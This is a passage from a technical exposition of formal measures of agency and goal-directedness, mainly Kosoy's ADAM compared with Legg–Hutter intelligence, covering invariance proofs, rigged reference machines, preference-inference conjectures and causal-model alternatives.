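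The contrived utility function no longer helps, because if U rewards only acting like π, then K(U) is about as large as K(π), which leaves nothing for g.

Kosoy intended the D term to block contrived priors in the same way, but it penalizes them too little. Suppose that π follows a fixed list of 1,000 random actions, and that U is the reward at the end of the list. Let ζ give half its weight to the universal mixture and half to an environment that gives reward 1 at the end if the agent has followed the list exactly, and 0 otherwise. Following the list earns an expected 1/2 from this environment plus a little from the mixture, while departing from it earns at most 1/2 in total. Any policy that does as well as π must therefore reproduce the list, which takes a program of about 1,000 bits.

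But ζ still gives the mixture half its weight, so D is at most 1 bit, and U needs only a few bits to specify the step that counts. The definition therefore assigns nearly 1,000 bits of goal-directed intelligence to a meaningless list. To prevent this, the measure has to count the description of the list wherever it is stored, including in the prior.

### ADAM

Kosoy's successor to this measure does so. The algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM, dates from 2023. It describes the agent's beliefs by a universal machine M, whose program lengths determine the weights of a universal mixture, and it subtracts the complexity of M along with that of the goal:

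g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as π's, for the goal U and the mixture based on M.

The term min K(π′) is the length of the shortest program that serves the goal at least as well as π does. It is usually more informative than K(π). For example, a paperclip maximiser that also hums a random tune of a million notes needs a program of more than a million bits. A program without the tune would make just as many paperclips, so the tune adds nothing to the score.

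K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both the goal U and the machine M. Describing them together can take fewer bits than describing them separately if they have something in common.

The supremum, written "sup", is the least number that no choice of U and M can exceed. In practice, ADAM uses the interpretation of the policy that scores highest after subtracting a penalty for that interpretation.

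All program lengths are measured relative to a separate machine, fixed in advance. The choice of that machine could in principle matter, though Kosoy designed the measure to limit its effect.

Suppose that π makes paperclips and that its own shortest program has 320 bits. With invented numbers, four interpretations might compare as follows.

| Interpretation of π | Cheapest equal policy | Goal and machine | Difference |
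|---|---|---|---|
| Wants paperclips, has ordinary beliefs | 300 | 40 | 260 |
| Wants to act exactly as π does | 320 | 325 | −5 |
| Wants paperclips, believes that departing from π would ruin everything | 320 | 365 | −45 |
| Wants to keep still | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The first interpretation gives 300 − 40 = 260 bits, and if no other gives more, the ADAM score is 260. The second and third fail because they contain a copy of π, and the bits needed for the copy cancel the bits it gains. The fourth has a goal that takes few bits to describe, but π achieves it so poorly that a 5-bit program does as well. The list of 1,000 random actions does no better than the second and third rows, because a machine that favours the list must contain it.

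The utility functions in ADAM take values between 0 and 1 and must be computable, meaning that a program can calculate U to any desired accuracy after reading a finite part of the history. Every such function is continuous, so an optimal policy always exists. The utility function in Wyeth and Hutter's waiting game does not meet this requirement, because however long the agent has waited, the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

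#### How high a score can be

The ADAM score of π cannot exceed K(π), because the shortest policy that does as well as π never needs more bits than π itself. If no program can match π for a suitable U and M, there is no finite minimum and the score is infinite. An AIXI-like agent with a simple goal can have an infinite score, provided that its machine does not make some computable policy optimal.

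A policy with a fixed number of internal states is a table that gives the next state and the next action for each combination of state and observation, so its limit is easy to estimate. With 1,000 states, two observations and two actions, the table has 2,000 entries. Each entry needs about 10 bits for the next state and 1 for the action, so the policy takes about 22,000 bits, and its score cannot be much higher than that. It is an open question whether any policies come close to this kind of limit.

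Kosoy conjectures that if a computable process turns coin tosses into policies, their average ADAM score exceeds the complexity of the process by at most a constant. A short program that generates random policies would then almost never produce a strongly agentic one, even though coin tosses are enough to produce complexity. The conjecture matches the intuition that a random list of actions pursues no particular goal, but nobody has derived it from the definition.

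#### A version that uses chances

ADAM counts the bits in a single program, whereas the formula for a fixed U used the chance that a random policy does at least as well. Kosoy also considers a version of ADAM with the chance:

g′(π) = sup over U and M of [ −log₂ Pr(π′ does at least as well as π) − K(U, M) ]

If the simplest policy that does equally well has 300 bits, the chance of drawing it at random is about 2^(−300), which corresponds to 300 bits. Other policies that do as well can only raise the chance and lower the score. If there were also a million of them with 310 bits each, the combined chance would be about 2^(−290), and subtracting 40 bits for the goal and the machine would give a score of 250 instead of 260. Whether the two versions can differ by more than a constant is another open question. A third version averages over goals and machines, weighted by simplicity, instead of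 choosing the best.

Kosoy slightly prefers the version with the least complex policy, because its properties are better understood. Like Υ, none of the versions is computable.

### Υ and ADAM side by side

Both measures use program lengths and a universal mixture. Υ measures how much reward an agent can expect, while ADAM measures how much of the agent's behavior a goal explains.

| | Υ | ADAM |
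|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Reward as the goal, and the machine that sets the weights | The machine that counts bits |
| Chosen to fit the agent | Nothing | The goal U and the machine M |
| Averages over | All environments, and therefore all the goals that their rewards express | Environments weighted by M, with a single goal |
| Gives a high score for | Earning reward, especially in simple environments | Serving a simple goal better than any short program can |
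| Scale | 0 to 1 | Bits, with no upper limit |

The difference in the second row matters most. Υ tests every agent against the same rewards, so an agent with its own goal scores lower whenever the rewards are for something else. ADAM scores an agent on the utility function it optimises best, then subtracts the length of that function's description. The paperclip maximiser gets a high score if only long programs can make as many paperclips. However, ADAM does not measure breadth of goals. An agent that can take on any task its users set gets no extra credit for this unless that flexibility serves the goal attributed to it.

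The policy "do nothing" scores close to the maximum Υ on Leike and Hutter's rigged reference machines. Its ADAM score, however, can never exceed the few bits that its program needs on an ordinary machine, whatever goal or beliefs one attributes to it. The policy that minimises expected reward gets the lowest possible Υ, but its ADAM score is close to AIXI's, because "as little reward as possible" is about as short a goal as "as much reward as possible".

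## 2023–2026: Whether goal-relative measures avoid the reference machine

ADAM searches over every machine M that could represent an agent's beliefs, but someone still has to choose a reference machine for counting the bits in policies, goals and M itself. Kosoy (2023) states in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that changing the reference machine changes any ADAM score by at most a constant; Υ has no comparable guarantee.

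### Why the score moves only by a constant

The proof needs only the two translators from the invariance theorem. Let a be the number of bits the new machine needs to imitate the old one, and b the number the old machine needs to imitate the new one. Now take any goal U and machine M. Which policies do at least as well as π depends on their expected utility under M, not on how anyone counts bits, so the competitors are the same on both reference machines. The cheapest competitor becomes at most a bits longer, and the description of U and M becomes at most b bits shorter. The difference between them can therefore rise by at most a + b. This is true of every interpretation, so it is true of the best one:

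new g(π) ≤ old g(π) + a + b

Exchanging the machines shows that the score can fall by no more than that either.

If a is 7 and b is 50, a score of 260 bits stays between 203 and 317. For Υ, a machine only 7 bits away from an ordinary one was enough to lower AIXI's score below 0.008. The effects differ because Υ puts program lengths in an exponent, where 7 bits divide a weight by 128, while ADAM adds and subtracts the lengths.

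*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proves a similar result for the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task, a quantity close to the first term of ADAM. There too, the constant depends on the two machines but not on the task.

### Rigging either machine

Rigging M does not inflate a score. Suppose "always go left" has an 8-bit program, and M is a dogmatic machine that makes it optimal. The shortest program for a policy that does equally well has at most 8 bits. The description of M has to specify the same policy, so subtracting its length from the length of that program gives about zero or less.

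A complicated policy gains no advantage either. To enforce a list of a million random moves, M must distinguish permitted moves from forbidden ones at every step. A short routine can use that check to recover the list, so M's description cannot be much shorter than the list.

Rigging the reference machine works better. A rigged machine could respond to the program "1" by printing a single chosen interpretation, with ordinary reward as the goal and the dogmatic M for "always go left". It would run any other program as usual, but only if 1,000 zeros came before it. Describing any policy would then take 1,000 extra bits, while describing this interpretation would take 1 bit.

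| Policy | ADAM on the ordinary machine | ADAM on the rigged machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | at most 8 | 1,008 − 1 = 1,007 |
| Paperclip maximiser | 260 | at most 1,007 |

The paperclip maximiser's usual interpretation still gives 260, because both of its terms grow by 1,000. Under the chosen interpretation, "always go left" does at least as well as the paperclip maximiser, so the maximiser can score at most 1,007 and no longer has a lead.

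This is consistent with the proof because a is 1,000 here. A 100-bit limit on translators would exclude this machine but still allow many of the machines that ruin Υ.

### Infinite scores and very large ones

AIXI's ADAM score is infinite, while a computable policy's score is at most roughly the policy's own complexity. Kosoy adds that computable policies can score arbitrarily high.

Adding a constant to an infinite score leaves it infinite, so the choice of reference machine does not affect which policies have infinite scores. Υ, by contrast, does not separate policies into those with finite and infinite scores. Not every version of AIXI has an infinite ADAM score. A version whose dogmatic prior makes it always go left behaves exactly like the 8-bit policy, so its score is at most 8, which seems right for a measure of behaviour.

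A lookup table can have an arbitrarily high ADAM score, just as it can have a high Υ, because some AIXI-like agents have infinite ADAM scores. Suppose the goal and machine of such an agent take 40 bits to describe. None of the finitely many programs shorter than 1,000 bits matches the agent's expected utility, so even the best of them falls short by some gap. Because the utility function is continuous, a table that copies the agent's actions for long enough comes closer than that. Any policy as good as the table therefore needs at least 1,000 bits, and the table scores at least 1,000 − 40 = 960. The same argument works with any other number in place of 1,000.

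For any two reference machines, some computable policies therefore have scores so large that a + b hardly matters. Switching machines can move two agents' scores in opposite directions by up to a + b each, so the agents keep their order if their scores differ by more than 2(a + b).

### Scores smaller than the constant

The guarantee is of little use for simple agents. If translators between two programming languages take 10,000 bits each, switching languages can change a score by up to 20,000 bits, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a paperclip maximiser that scores 260 bits.

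A thermostat is a harder case, because even a small translator matters. One can describe it as a switch that turns the heating on below 20 degrees, or as something that wants the room to be at 20 degrees. The two descriptions are about equally long, so the thermostat's score is close to zero. A reference machine might give −4 if it has a convenient instruction for switches, or 4 if it has one for targets, so it would be odd to treat either sign as a fact about the thermostat.

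Interpreting small scores requires a reason to prefer one reference machine. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) offers a possible reason, though in a different context. It places an agent inside an environment that can carry out any computation and uses that environment as the canonical reference machine. For agents that share such a world, this is less arbitrary than picking a programming language. But a researcher would still have to decide how a state of the world encodes a program, and comparing agents from two worlds would again require a translator.

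### Naming the goal is not enough

ADAM is stable because it searches over M and penalizes the description of M. A measure with a specified utility function but a fixed prior does neither, so it lacks this stability, as the button game shows. In that game, the measure for a fixed goal and a fixed mixture counted how rarely a random policy does as well as the policy being measured. The table compares two of the four policies under the ordinary mixture and the dogmatic mixture for "always press white", with ε = 0.01.

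| Policy | Utility, ordinary | Agency, ordinary | Utility, dogmatic | Agency, dogmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, then adapt | 1.04 | 3.00 bits | about 0.01 | 0.68 bits |
| White, white | 1.00 | 0.68 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 bit |

The goal is total reward throughout, yet the order reverses.

The same weakness appears in a version of ADAM meant for inferring what an agent wants. Kosoy simplifies that problem by assuming that the agent's prior is known, which fixes M and leaves only the goal to find:

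g_M(π) = sup over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

The plausible goals are those with the highest difference or close to it. Subtracting the goal's complexity still rules out "act exactly as π does", but the formula no longer subtracts the complexity of M. If M is the dogmatic machine for a list of 1,000 random moves, ordinary reward as a goal explains the list very well. The simplest policy that does equally well needs about 1,000 bits and the goal perhaps 10, so the score is about 990. With an ordinary M, the list would score around zero.

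Kosoy acknowledges that this version is stable only if M stays fixed while the reference machine changes. The hope is that different choices of M will still yield similar inferred goals for a highly agentic policy, though no one expects this for something without agency, such as a rock.

Inferring the prior together with the goal creates another ambiguity. Suppose a traveller who can pack for rain or sun packs for rain. The traveller may think rain has a probability of 0.8 and value being prepared at 1 in either weather, or may think rain has a probability of 0.5 and value being prepared at 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in sun. In both cases, packing for rain is four times as valuable as packing for sun, so the choice of luggage can't reveal which explanation is correct. Kosoy therefore suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility.

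### Does an ideal agent have a unique goal?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a preference for simple explanations cannot separate what an agent wants from how well it plans. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose. They conclude that inferring an agent's preferences requires normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

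Kosoy argues the opposite, reasoning that contrived goals fail ADAM's test. But ADAM arguably contains an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for, namely that a policy can score highly only for goals it serves well. An expert at losing therefore scores highly for the goal of losing, and ADAM cannot represent that player as someone who wants to win but chooses moves that lose.

For an ideal agent with a known prior, Kosoy proposed a uniqueness conjecture. Suppose that the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂, and that its score is infinite. Then near any history, the conjecture says, there are numbers α > 0 and β such that

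U₁ = α × U₂ + β

Rescaling or shifting a utility function never changes a choice, so the function's scale and zero point can't be inferred from choices. Other transformations can change choices. For example, an agent that prefers a guaranteed utility of 0.6 to an even chance of 1 or 0 would prefer the gamble if all utilities were squared, because the guaranteed option would then have a utility of 0.36 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.5.

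The conjecture was false as first stated. A commenter asked whether one could change the utility function only in situations far from any the optimal policy reaches, for example by valuing a bizarre Go position at −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed and gave a counterexample in which U₂ equals U₁ except after some action the policy never takes, where U₂ is always 0. This only makes that action less attractive, so the policy is optimal for both utility functions.

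An ideal agent's behaviour thus does not show how bad the agent considers the things it avoids. This matters for Kosoy's intended use, an AI that infers a person's goals and pursues them better than the person could. Such an AI may reach situations the person would never have entered.

A possible repair lets utility depend only on observations, not on actions. A separate comment challenges this version with two utility functions, 1 − 2^(−k) and 1 − 3^(−k), where k is the length of the unbroken run of a particular symbol at the start of the agent's observations. Both increase with k. The comment describes a machine that assigns probability 3/4 to an environment in which one action always prolongs the run and the other ends it. The table gives bounds on how far each action, taken after n symbols, falls short of a utility of 1.

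| Utility function | Prolonging action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2^(−k) | at most 5/8 × 2^(−n) | at least 6/8 × 2^(−n) |
| 1 − 3^(−k) | at most 4/8 × 3^(−n) | at least 6/8 × 3^(−n) |

Always prolonging the run is best for both utility functions, but no fixed α turns 3^(−n) into 2^(−n) for every large n. The comment acknowledges that this policy has a small score because it is so simple. The counterexample therefore does not refute the repaired conjecture for agents with infinite scores. Kosoy thinks that some version of the conjecture may still be true, and has suggested comparing the two utility functions only on histories that the policy can produce, or requiring the policy to be optimal even after actions it would not take.

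### Strong players with short programs

A more basic objection is that a powerful optimiser can have a short program. Another comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a program that contains a goal, a general search procedure and a number that sets how thoroughly it searches. That number can be enormous yet take few bits to specify, because a fast-growing function can produce it from a small number k. The program needs K(U) bits for the goal, a constant for the procedure and about log₂ k bits for k, so subtracting K(U) leaves little. The comment presents this as a heuristic argument, since some unusual goal might explain the program better.

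For example, suppose the rules of Go take 1,000 bits and a routine for searching every possible line of play takes another 200. If the agent plays the side that wins under perfect play, this 1,200-bit program wins every game. Specifying the goal "win at Go" also requires the rules, so it takes at least 1,000 bits. No player can therefore score more than 200 bits for that goal. This holds even for a neural network with 10 million bits of weights, because exhaustive search is a shorter policy that does at least as well.

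Kosoy accepted the point and replied that ADAM without limits on computation is only "a toy model". A realistic version would replace K with a measure that accounts for computing resources, such as the 2020 measure that combines program length with memory use and the logarithms of computing times.

Penalizing the use of computing resources may help less than it seems to. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, so a search that visits each of them once takes at least 10^170 steps, or about 2^565. If each doubling of time adds 1 bit and memory adds nothing, the total for exhaustive search rises from 1,200 bits to 1,765, and the limit on a Go player's score rises from 200 to about 765. Almost none of the network's 10 million bits would still count toward its score. Kosoy's 2020 measure allows a different penalty for each resource, and someone has to choose those penalties. Exhaustive search would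 have a higher total than the network only if each doubling of time added about 18,000 bits, even ignoring the network's own running time.

Counting time also weakens the invariance result. A translator adds a fixed number of bits to a program's length, but it may slow the program down by more than a fixed factor. If it squares the running time, it doubles the logarithm of that time, so the difference between the two machines grows with the length of the computation. The 2020 measure avoids part of this problem by describing the running policy as a circuit, whose size does not depend on the machine, but the time needed to construct the circuit still depends on it.

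### Causal models instead of program lengths

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, uses no universal machine. It measures how well a goal predicts what a system does, compared with guessing at random. The researcher supplies a causal model of the situation and specifies which variable is the decision and which one the goal concerns.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. For each level of success that a cheese-seeking mouse could have, the method constructs the most random behaviour with that level of success. It then picks the level that best predicts the real mouse. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the score is

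0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as predictable. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change either score.

The score depends on the choice of causal model, much as Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so its score for cheese is 0. But if the researcher picks the mouse's own movement as the target, "wants to go left" predicts it perfectly and the score is 0.69. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. It proposes leaving the actions out of the target, and mentions penalizing complex goals,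 as ADAM does, as an alternative. It also warns that the score will be misleadingly low if researchers don't measure the variable the system pursues.

An advantage of the method is that a computer can calculate the score for small problems. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a windy grid of 40 squares without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies could succeed. When the method searched for a goal instead of being given one, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal therefore predicted its path better than the true one.

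Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. Some of their cases are weak. For example, every mouse in a grid without cheese scores 0 for seeking cheese, which they treat as a defect. But *Measuring Goal-Directedness* interprets the score as evidence of a goal, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence that a mouse seeks it.

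Their question about the level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. Further tests could distinguish some of these goals, and ADAM would favour the one with the shortest description among those that explain the behaviour equally well. But the descriptions may differ by only a few bits, and then which is shortest depends on the reference machine.

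### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to its inputs. They argue that applying each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not settle. A person holding a stick could count as an agent with or without the stick. Whether something is the source of its actions can depend on which causal variables an observer includes. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule linking inputs to outputs must change.

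Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees and so could be described as having that as its goal. They also note that a utility function of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. ADAM handles both cases on any ordinary reference machine. The broken thermostat has a very short program, so its score is tiny, and if all histories are equally good, the shortest policy does as well as any other.

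One could accept that ADAM's reference machine is a frame and still deny that it makes every verdict arbitrary, because the invariance proof limits the effect of changing the machine, and infinite scores are unaffected. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work.

Their point about boundaries is more damaging, because ADAM takes the agent's inputs and outputs as given. Suppose someone plays Go by copying the moves that a phone suggests. If the agent is the person and the phone together, its policy is that of a strong player. If the agent is the person alone, its policy is "play whatever the screen shows", which needs only a few bits. These are two different policies, not one policy measured on two machines, so the invariance constant does not limit the difference between their scores.
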